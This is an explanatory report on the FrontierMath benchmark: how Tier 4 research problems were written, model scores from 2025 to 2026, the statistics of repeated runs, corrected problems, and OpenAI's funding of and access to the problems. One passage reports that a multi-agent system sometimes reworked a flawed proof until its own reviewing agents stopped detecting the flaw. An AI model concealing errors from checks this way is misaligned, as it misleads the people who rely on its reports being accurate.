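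Son and colleagues' results suggest that more specialists would not have helped much without more time. Their team of researchers with PhDs scored below the best undergraduate teams, which had olympiad experience. Son and colleagues attributed this to the format, since a 4.5-hour limit favors people trained to find short solutions quickly, and a broad set of problems gives specialists few chances to use deep knowledge of one field. They also noticed that people tended to skip long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially hard, while the models' effort was similar whatever the length. Their contestants had far less time per problem than those at MIT, so speed probably mattered more in their contest. Still, the MIT teams solved only two of the sixteen advanced problems, even though Epoch AI had chosen the problems to suit the specialists present.

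The selection of problems worked in the opposite direction, because people did not face problems from fields they did not know. Epoch AI thought it very likely that AI systems were already superhuman on the full benchmark in 2025, if broad knowledge counts as part of mathematical ability. Nobody has measured the net effect of these factors. A human baseline for the whole base set would need specialists in every field it covers, with enough time to work as they normally do.

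### No human score for Tier 4

Tier 4 has no comparable human baseline. Epoch AI publishes model scores for it and estimates of how long the problems take, but no human score. Another afternoon competition like the one at MIT would not produce one, because Epoch AI estimates that the hardest FrontierMath problems can take a specialist several days. A single problem could therefore require as many working hours as a whole MIT team had for all 23.

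Finding suitable solvers would be at least as difficult. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, describes its intended solver as a professional mathematician, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Even they would need to work in the right field. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians outside analytic and algebraic number theory cannot even parse one public sample, by the number theorist Ken Ono. Each problem would need its own specialist, other than its author. Excluding authors removed one general problem from the MIT competition, but in a narrow research field it could rule out one of the few people able to attempt the question.

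## Tier 4: fifty research problems and the first year of scores

Epoch AI added a fourth tier because models were improving on the base set much faster than expected. Yang-Hui He recalls that the general feeling at the launch was that the problems would be safe for years and that no model would pass 5%. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports that by April 2025, Elliot Glazer had found that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems and moved on to a harder set.

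OpenAI also commissioned this set (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI had thought some of the 50 problems might stay unsolved for decades, but within a year AI systems had solved more than half of the private ones at least once.

### How Epoch AI collected the problems

Finding authors was difficult at first. The mathematician Aravind Asok (2025) recounts in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that Epoch AI began by offering mathematicians money for individual problems, but many doubted the offer was genuine and others had no interest in the money.

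To speed things up, Epoch AI held a two-day symposium in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025. About thirty mathematicians came, most of them from California. Epoch AI paid for their travel and lodging and gave each a stipend of $1,500. The mathematicians signed a nondisclosure agreement that covered only the problems. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* names five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry.

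Epoch AI told participants beforehand to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. At the symposium, they worked with colleagues in nearby fields to make the problems harder for current AI models. The judges gave a prize for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

As in the base set, answers had to be checkable by computer and hard to guess. Asok also lists a requirement that any computation in the author's own solution finish in under an hour on ordinary hardware.

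These requirements exclude much of what mathematicians do. Researchers often don't know whether a question has an answer within reach, and many mathematicians think that knowing a problem is solvable makes it far easier. Asok reports that most participants therefore saw their task as writing suitable problems rather than research problems. One geometer found it hard to write interesting problems under the constraints. A Tier 4 problem may require research-level knowledge and technique, but it is guaranteed to have an answer and calculations that a computer can handle.

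Participants spent most of the first day watching models attempt their draft problems. When a model got one right, its reasoning sometimes showed that it had solved a much simpler problem that happened to have the same answer. The participants revised their drafts in response, and they worried about any problem that a model seemed close to solving.

The problem writers had adjusted many problems until the models of May 2025 failed at them, so those models were likely to score close to zero in July, however hard the problems were for mathematicians. The scores of later models are more informative, because the writers could not test their drafts on models that did not yet exist.

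### From a theorem to a seventy-digit integer

Ken Ono's public sample, which Yang-Hui He reprints in full, shows how an author can turn research into a problem whose answer is a single integer. It defines two functions, F and G, of a complex number z. F is a mock theta function, one of a family of series that Srinivasa Ramanujan described in 1920. As z approaches certain fractions, F and G both grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches a finite number. Finding that number is the research-level part. Ono and two co-authors had already proved a formula that gives it as a short sum.

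The rest of the problem makes the answer hard to guess. The solver first needs the smallest prime ℓ₁ that meets four conditions from different parts of number theory. One of them involves the class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails in the number system built from √−ℓ₁. This class number must itself be a prime, ℓ₂, of at least 5. Another condition is that the curve Y² = X³ − ℓ₁²X has no rational points except the three where Y = 0. A short search gives ℓ₁ = 227 and ℓ₂ = 5. The solver then takes the limit of

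F − G + F/G − G/F

as z approaches ℓ₁/(4ℓ₂) = 227/20. The last two terms are a distraction. F and G grow without limit but stay a bounded distance apart, so both ratios approach 1 and cancel out. The limit that remains, α, is a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The solver finds the simplest such polynomial, evaluates it at 227 and at 5, adds the two results, raises the sum to the fourth power and divides by a small whole number. The answer has about seventy digits.

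As with the Chebyshev sample, a solver needs only the right value, not a proof. They could find the formula in a paper or, in principle, compute F − G to hundreds of decimal places very close to 227/20 and work backwards from the digits to the polynomial.

### The scores from July 2025 to May 2026

The table lists the main results on the 48 private problems of version 1, before the corrections of June 2026.

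| Date | System | How it took the test | Solved | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Epoch AI's standard setup | 3 | 6% | 3.5 points |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Standard setup, many connection errors | 1 | 2% | 2.1 points |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Web app | 5 | 10% | 4.4 points |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Web app | 6 | 13% | 4.8 points |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Standard setup | 6 (later 7) | 13% (later 15%) | 4.8 points |
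| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Standard setup | 9 | 19% | 5.6 points |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Web app | 15 | 31% | 6.7 points |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Access before release | 18 | 38% | 7.0 points |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Published by OpenAI | 19 | 40% | 7.1 points |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Its own tools, no token limit | 23 | 48% | 7.2 points |

In mid-July 2025, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that o4-mini was in the lead and that most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, had solved no problems. xAI's Grok 4 solved one problem, which other models had already solved, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. At that point, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems. Connection errors affected eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts, and Epoch AI says that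 such attempts were generally marked wrong, so the score may understate what the model could do.

In October, Epoch AI tested three systems that use a lot of computing power on each question: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. None could yet be run automatically, so staff typed the problems into the companies' web apps, where the models could also search the web. GPT-5 Pro solved the most problems, with six. The number of problems that at least one model had solved rose to nine.

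The total rose to 17 in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved four new problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff again used the website, this time because the standard setup kept timing out. By March the total was 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 19 correct answers for GPT-5.5 Pro, 11 (22.9%) for Claude Opus 4.7 and eight (16.7%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

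The May record came from Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of many cooperating agents that runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI co-mathematician* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19% on its own, one problem more than in OpenAI's table. A coordinating agent divides the work among parallel teams. Some agents search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs, and others review the results and send back faulty work. The system normally discusses a project with its user, so for this test Google's researchers removed the conversation and required a final answer within 48 hours. Most attempts finished well before that.

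With more computing power and a different way of working, the same language model rose from 19% to 48%, but it is unclear which change mattered more. Programming plausibly helped, because the co-mathematician keeps its files and can build larger programs than the standard setup allows. On one of Google's own test problems, about geometric tilings, it rewrote the core of the question as a standard type of logic puzzle and passed it to a specialized solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder.

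The co-mathematician solved 23 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that others had. Earlier systems must therefore have solved 22 between them (23 − 3 + 2), and the number solved by at least one system rose to 25 of 48.

### What 48 problems can distinguish

In October, GPT-5 Pro led Deep Think by one problem, or 2.1 points. Assuming the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.8² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.5 points, about three times the gap.

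A better test compares the two systems problem by problem, since both faced the same ones. Only problems that exactly one of them solved can show which is stronger. If the systems are equally good, each of these is like a fair coin toss. A one-problem lead means the tosses split 1–0, 2–1, 3–2 or so on, which is the closest result possible for an odd number of tosses. So solving six problems against five is no evidence that GPT-5 Pro was better, and Epoch AI called the difference not statistically significant.

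Epoch AI had asked Deep Think to give its answers as Python code. In some cases the answer was right but the code was missing or malformed. Staff marked these as correct, which added one problem to Deep Think's Tier 4 score. Under strict marking it would have had four problems against six, widening the gap from one problem to two.

The coin-toss test also implies that a lead of fewer than six problems (12.5 points) is never significant at the usual 5% threshold. If one system solves five problems that the other misses, and the other solves none in return, the lead is five. Two equal systems would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵). With six problems the figure is 3%. Often the lead has to be larger than six, because the weaker system also solves something that the stronger one missed.

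Even GPT-5.2 Pro's jump to 31%, from the previous record of 19%, is borderline. Before its run, models had solved 13 problems, including the nine that Gemini 3 Pro solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, so Gemini 3 Pro solved at most two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed. The same reasoning applies to the co-mathematician, which missed only two of the 22 problems that earlier systems had solved.

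| Comparison | Problems solved | Possible splits of the problems that only one solved | Probability of so uneven a split if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 and 5 | 1–0, 2–1, 3–2 and so on | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 15 and 9 | 6–0, 7–1 or 8–2 | 3% to 11% |
| AI co-mathematician and GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 and 19 | 4–0, 5–1 or 6–2 | 13% to 29% |
| AI co-mathematician and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 and 9 | 14–0, 15–1 or 16–2 | Under 0.2% |

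The co-mathematician was almost certainly better at this test than the model it runs on, but its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be luck. Tier 4 was a good measure of progress over a year, since the rise from three solved problems to 23 is far too large to be chance, but it was a poor way to rank the leading systems in any given month.

### Six problems, six problems, eight in all

Soon after the October test, OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro through its API, and Epoch AI ran it again in the standard setup. It again solved six problems. Epoch AI counted eight different solved problems across the two runs, so GPT-5 Pro must have solved four in both, two only in the web app and two only in the standard setup.

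If a model has probability pᵢ of solving problem i in a single run, it solves an average of Σpᵢ problems per run and Σpᵢ² problems in both of two runs. If GPT-5 Pro had a one-in-eight chance on each of the 48 problems, it would average six solved problems per run, but two runs would have an average of only 0.75 solved problems in common (48/64). If it always solved the same six, two runs would have all six in common.

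The observed overlap of four is in between. It would fit a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each of nine problems and no chance on the other 39. On average, such a model would solve 9 × 2/3 = 6 problems per run, 9 × 4/9 = 4 in both runs, and eight at least once. Other combinations fit too, and the two runs used different setups, which may explain part of the difference. But the 13% score does not mean that GPT-5 Pro could reliably solve six particular problems and none of the other 42.

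The nine-problem model also gives an idea of how much a system's score varies when it retakes the same test. The standard deviation is √(9 × 2/3 × 1/3) ≈ 1.4 problems, or about 3 points. This is smaller than the standard error in the table of scores, which also accounts for chance in which 48 problems were written, but larger than GPT-5 Pro's lead over Deep Think.

More runs increase the number of problems solved at least once. GPT-5.4, a cheaper model than GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 27.1% (13 problems) in a single run, according to OpenAI's table. When Epoch AI ran it ten more times at its highest reasoning effort, it solved 18 different problems, as many as GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run. It solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before, but only in one of the ten runs.

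### The January 2026 repair

While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI discovered that two of the 48 problems were faulty. The grading program for one of them had rejected correct answers. Epoch AI regraded the answers from earlier runs, and GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at medium, high and xhigh effort each gained a point.

The other problem was wrong as stated, so regrading could not help. Epoch AI corrected the statement and gave the new version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) failed even though it could reason for longer than GPT-5.2 (high), because the result of a single attempt at one problem can depend a lot on luck.

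Each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points, and the corrections were large compared with the gaps between models. GPT-5 Pro's score rose from six problems to seven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* had given GPT-5.2 Thinking 14.6%, or seven problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* lists GPT-5.2 (xhigh) at 17%, or eight problems. It also gives GPT-5.2 Pro 31%, or 15 problems, so that total very probably includes both repaired problems, in which case the model would have scored 13 (27%) without the repair.

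Gemini 3 Pro stayed at nine, so the repair increased GPT-5.2 Pro's lead from four problems, which could not have been significant, to six, which might be. Epoch AI did not retest models that had scored 10% or less, so their scores could be one problem too low. The review of the whole benchmark later in 2026 found many more faulty problems, and some of the problems that no model solved in this first year may have had wrong reference answers.

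### How models solved the problems

Epoch AI asked several of the specialists who wrote Tier 4 problems to judge the models' solutions. Some recognized the mathematics they had intended. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a problem by Jonathan Novak about a limit from random matrix theory, and Novak told Epoch AI that the model's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. He added that the problem belonged to a fairly large class that can be solved with essentially the same argument. The model therefore only needed to apply a known method correctly.

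GPT-5.2 Pro's work on a problem by Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology and geometry, was stronger evidence. After the model solved the original, Hass proposed a harder version, which Epoch AI reports it also solved. A memorized answer or a lucky guess would have helped little with the new version. Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to his problem. Ono judged a solution favorably overall but thought its written explanation lacked some rigor.

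GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had already solved. Pantone considered the solutions valid but said both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI had said that the symposium made Tier 4 harder to game with shortcuts than the base set. That may be true, but the problem writers had checked their problems against the shortcuts available to models in early 2025, and later models were better at calculation.

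A public problem from the easier tiers, about a procedure called stack-sorting, shows what a numerical shortcut can look like. Most of the solution comes from a formula published in 2020. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, although it cited the wrong paper. At other times it tried to derive the formula, and Epoch AI found that it succeeded only by computing the answer for small cases and extrapolating.

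Published research can also provide a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. A contributor to the benchmark said that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, but a model later found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

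Whether this counts against the models depends on what Tier 4 is supposed to measure. Mathematicians routinely use the literature, and finding an obscure preprint that the specialist had missed is useful research. But when a model found the key step in a paper, the problem tested less originality than its author intended. Epoch AI argues that knowledge and creativity are partly interchangeable, because someone who knows more mathematics has to invent less.

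Ratings of the problems in Tiers 1–3 support this view. The problems' authors had rated each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was much weaker (−0.09) and could be due to chance. Either the model was creative enough for most of these problems or, as Epoch AI thinks more likely, it often found a way to solve them without creativity. All three correlations are small, so the ratings explain little of the difference between the problems it solved and those it missed.

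### Does a correct answer need a proof?

Asok reports that many of the mathematicians at the symposium said openly that they would not count a correct answer, even to one of their own problems, as understanding. Matolcsi similarly objects that the format does not test proofs.

One problem that was still unsolved in January 2026 shows that a final-answer test can sometimes penalize a missing proof. Its author thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had met the same question in his own research, where he needed to prove the assumption and found that the truth was subtler. A model that skips the proof can still answer correctly if the assumption is true. The test therefore detects missing proofs only when the natural guess is false, and authors cannot design every problem that way.

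The main argument for automatic grading is scale. The ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 alone produced up to 480 answers to research-level problems, and a program can check them all the same day. Grading 480 proofs would require specialists in every field to read long arguments that might contain subtle errors.

First Proof, a test that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published in February 2026, asks for proofs, which people have to check. Its ten questions arose in the authors' own research, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Yang-Hui He attributes the small number of questions to the time that checking takes, and reports that Gemini had solved six of the ten by September. The standard error of that score is about 15 percentage points, more than twice that of any score in the Tier 4 table. Grading proofs measures something closer to research, but with so few questions, First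 Proof is even worse than Tier 4 at ranking models.

AI reviewers could grade far more proofs than people can, but they were not fully reliable in early 2026. *AI co-mathematician* reports that its system occasionally revised a flawed argument until its reviewing agents could no longer detect the flaw. Such an argument can also be hard for people to untangle.

A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every logical step by computer, avoids this problem. In 2025 it would have been impractical to require Lean proofs for problems from so many fields. Yang-Hui He notes that even in January 2026 Lean's main library had no definition of the Bessel function, a basic tool of mathematical physics. But by September of that year, Claude had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. A new benchmark could therefore require proofs and still be graded automatically, as long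 as someone first states each problem correctly in Lean.

As a compromise, Epoch AI graded every Tier 4 answer by program and asked some authors to read solutions to their own problems. Their reviews revealed the numerical shortcuts and the forgotten preprint, which the scores alone would not have shown. But Epoch AI published reviews for only a few of the 25 problems that AI systems had solved by May 2026, and it did not choose those problems at random. The reviews show that some of the solutions were real mathematics, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

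## Repeated runs on Tiers 1–3: which problems were within reach

By October 2025, no model had solved more than 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 in a single run. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI then counted the problems that any model had solved at least once across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, and found 165, or 57%.

Burnham treated this count as a rough measure of what was "within reach", reasoning that if a model finds the right ideas for a problem even once, later models will probably find them more often. This argument works only because the answers are hard to guess.

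Earlier research suggested that the total might keep rising with more runs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that when models attempted the same problems repeatedly, the share solved at least once often grew with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On FrontierMath, a second run of GPT-5 added 5.4 points to its 29%. At that rate, GPT-5 would solve nearly the whole set after 13 doublings (8,192 runs).

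### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

To test whether growth continued like this, Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 with ten times the then-standard token limit. Because of a software bug, the runs used medium reasoning effort instead of the high effort Burnham had intended. This probably mattered little, since the two settings scored 25% and 27% under the old limit.

Burnham reported the results as pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N runs. A model with probability pᵢ of solving problem i in one run fails N times in a row with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so its expected score is

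pass@N = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all problems.

The probabilities are unknown, but 32 runs are enough to estimate pass@N for any N up to 32. The standard estimate, given in Singh and Singh's *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), averages over every possible set of N of the available runs. For example, a problem that GPT-5 solved in four of 32 runs would count as 0.70 of a solved problem in pass@8, because 70% of the possible sets of eight runs include at least one success.

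| Runs of GPT-5 (N) | Problems solved | Pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The counts for fewer than 32 runs appear to be rounded averages, which would explain why 123 problems and 43% don't quite match.

If GPT-5 had had the same 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have solved 50% of the set and eight runs 94%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling, shows that real results are lower than this calculation predicts whenever attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5's attempts clearly did, since two runs solved 85 problems each but only 101 between them, which means they had about 69 in common on average (85 + 85 − 101). GPT-5 mostly solved the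 same problems from run to run and mostly failed on the same ones.

Each doubling also added about one point less than the one before. Burnham extended this pattern, which gives half a point more from 32 to 64 runs and nothing after that. Allowing for gains to continue somewhat longer, Burnham guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, but could not rule out very slow growth without limit.

Each additional run adds, on average, no more than the one before it, because the problems still unsolved tend to be the harder ones. Runs 17 to 32 added 1.5 points, so runs 33 to 48 and runs 49 to 64 can each be expected to add at most 1.5. The next doubling, to 64 runs, could therefore add anywhere from zero to three points. By the same argument, the doubling after that, to 128, could add up to six, so this argument alone doesn't show where the gains would stop.

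When a curve flattens, the model may have no chance of solving the remaining problems, or a tiny chance of solving many of them. Singh and Singh prove that results from n runs per problem generally cannot determine what happens beyond n runs, even if the benchmark has unlimited problems. They tested this on public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Using only what 16 attempts would have shown, they could not determine the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000. The highest possible value was between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the benchmark.

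Burnham also chose ten problems at random from those that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could have solved many more problems with somewhat more attempts, but ten is a small sample. Suppose that GPT-5 could have solved 30 of the 125 unsolved problems within 100 attempts, enough to add ten points to the total. A random draw of ten would still have missed all 30 about 6% of the time. The check could also easily miss problems that GPT-5 solves very rarely. Burnham gave the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. He would still have called that problem within reach, but GPT-5 would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and 132 attempts would all fail 88% of the time.

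### Adding the other models

The 57% came from 127 runs, which Burnham sorted into six groups.

| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 problems |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Experiments with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

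Of the 165 problems, 140 had been solved by at least two groups. Burnham concluded that models from different companies had similar strengths, so if one could solve a problem, another probably could too. In its 32 runs, GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other group had solved.

ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web, contributed 14. OpenAI ran it 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Burnham attributed the difference to web search. FrontierMath has no problems that a solver can simply look up, but some require adapting an obscure result, which is easier for a model that can find the paper.

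This explanation is plausible, but nobody had run the same model with and without search. Burnham described ChatGPT Agent as the only system in the collection with a search tool, whereas according to Epoch AI's own evaluation, Deep Think could search too. That fits the explanation rather well, since in a single run Deep Think solved two problems that no other group had.

Repeated runs also changed the order of the two leading systems. ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in one run, slightly fewer than GPT-5. Over 16 runs, it solved 49% at least once, compared with 45% for GPT-5.

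### The estimate of a 70% ceiling

Burnham then estimated how far the 57% would rise if Epoch AI kept rerunning all these models indefinitely.

| Step | Adds | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems already solved at least once | – | 57% | Count |
| More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | 7 points | 64% | Extrapolation from the shrinking gains |
| More runs of all other models | 6 points | 70% | Guess, borrowed from ChatGPT Agent |

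ChatGPT Agent's gains from doubling the number of runs were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. If the gains keep falling by about one point each time, the next three will be 3, 2 and 1, a total of six. GPT-5 adds its remaining half a point, and Burnham rounded the sum up to seven. The other models had no comparable curve. They had solved only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had, which suggested they had little to add, but Burnham nevertheless gave them the same six points as ChatGPT Agent.

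Burnham also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, although most of the problems solved so far had been solved by more than one group. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so Burnham thought the true ceiling was probably below 70%.

The weak point is the extrapolation. ChatGPT Agent's gains fit another pattern equally well, in which each gain is about five-sixths of the last, giving 6.9, 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 points. If that pattern continued, the remaining gains would total about 20 points instead of six, and ChatGPT Agent alone would approach 69%. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use the model, since getting most of the way there would take thousands of runs, but it matters a great deal when estimating what the model could ever solve.

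Burnham applied an assumed error rate only after estimating the ceiling. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. To be safe, Burnham assumed that 10% were faulty and counted them all among the 30% that models would never solve. That left 20% of the benchmark as sound problems that were too hard for the models of the time.

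### Solve rates by tier

Models had solved a larger share of the lower tiers, but the 57% total gives little indication of how much larger. Tiers 1 and 2 make up about 60% of the base set, so models could have reached 57% without solving anything in Tier 3. The 70% ceiling is slightly more informative, because reaching it would require solving at least a quarter of Tier 3, even if models solved all of Tiers 1 and 2.

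In a single run, Deep Think, which also scored 29%, solved only about half of Tier 1 and less of each harder tier. Epoch AI saw the same pattern in GPT-5. Half of Tier 1 accounts for about 10 of Deep Think's 29 percentage points. The other 19 must have come from Tiers 2 and 3, where it solved about 24% of the problems on average. So the best models of late 2025 still failed many of the easiest problems while solving a fair number of harder ones.

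### Reliability or new solves

Burnham proposed using the list of 165 problems to interpret later scores. If a new model improves only on the list, it has become more reliable on problems that some model had already solved. If it solves many problems that no model had solved before, Burnham would count that as a meaningful advance in capability.

A model that solved the 165 problems every time would still be far more useful than a collection of models that had each solved some of them once. A mathematician who runs GPT-5 32 times gets 32 answers to each problem and has no answer key to identify the right one. Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts directly improve performance where a computer can check the answers, as with code and formal proofs. Elsewhere, common ways of choosing an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

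The boundary between the two kinds of progress is somewhat blurred. The list includes a problem that one model solved once in 127 runs, but leaves out any problem that GPT-5 would have first solved on its 200th attempt. A later model that solves such a problem may only be much more likely to succeed at something GPT-5 could already do occasionally.

### What happened next

Just before Burnham's study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores so far and projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. It warned that progress on FrontierMath was hard to interpret because the difficulty tiers and types of model varied, and that the true uncertainty was greater than the statistical range around its curves. Burnham found 70% believable because models had already solved nearly that share of the problems at least once.

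However, greater reliability alone could not have raised the score to 70%. That score means solving 203 problems, and only 165 were on the list, so at least 38 would have to be new, about a third of the improvement from GPT-5's 85.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI. That is about 145 problems in one run, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs or ChatGPT Agent in 16. It is also fewer than the 165 problems that models had already solved at least once, so the whole gain could have come from solving those problems more reliably. Epoch AI did not publish how many of the solved problems were new, although it had done so for Tier 4 in January. While 50% was still the record, the FrontierMath team expected the benchmark to saturate within a year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning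 Benchmarks*.

Only a few months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was out by mid-June 2026, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The forecast of 70% was therefore right about the timing and, if anything, too cautious, but the score was on version 2 of the benchmark. An Epoch AI review in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, far more than the 10% Burnham had assumed, so some problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may have been impossible to answer correctly.

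Fable 5's score corresponds to about 248 of the 285 private problems in version 2. Even if it solved every problem on Burnham's list, at least 83 of its correct answers were to problems that no model had solved by October 2025. GPT-5 might also have solved some of those if the problem statement or answer key had been correct. Rerunning the 2025 models on version 2 would show how many, and would also more fairly test the 70% ceiling, which applied only to those models.

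## OpenAI's ownership of the problems and the held-out test

A rising score shows progress in mathematics only if the models have not learned the answers beforehand. Epoch AI does not give most developers the problems or the solutions. OpenAI, whose models have set many of the benchmark's records, is the exception because it paid for FrontierMath, owns the problems and has most of the solutions.

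### How the arrangement came out

The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge any support from OpenAI. Epoch AI added a one-sentence acknowledgement in the fifth version, which it posted on 20 December 2024, about seven hours before the livestream in which OpenAI announced o3.

In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the problems objected in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had told contributors to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors, and the contractor believed most contributors took this to mean no AI company would see the problems. The Decoder reports that the contributors' nondisclosure agreements covered only the problems themselves, and that most contributors expected Epoch AI alone to use their work. The contractor also pointed out that many people will work for a nonprofit for less than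 they would charge OpenAI.

Tamay Besiroglu replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the benchmark's funder or the funder's access to the data until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. In its clarification later that month, however, Epoch AI said that the agreement had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, without naming the company, but left many others unaware.

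Epoch AI had asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the benchmark's launch in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed OpenAI's support but not the terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which cites the episode as an example of weak institutional independence, dates the disclosure of the funding and the access to the day of the o3 announcement. But by Epoch AI's account, it explained the access and ownership only in January 2025.

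Epoch AI says it turned to OpenAI after approaching several potential funders. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make that information public. Its later publications disclose more. The posts about GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all give the number of Tier 4 problems OpenAI can see. When xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

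### What OpenAI can see

Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. In March 2026, Epoch AI gave these figures for the private set of version 1:

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
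| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statement of every held-out problem and lacks only the solution. In Tier 4 it has neither.

Epoch AI's early descriptions of the held-out problems were inconsistent. Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong read as if a set that OpenAI had never seen already existed, but Elliot Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes Glazer as promising an "airtight" test of o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen before. In its later clarification, Epoch AI described an unfinished set of 50 problems whose statements OpenAI would receive. The test could be airtight in Glazer's sense only if Epoch AI ran it before giving OpenAI the statements.

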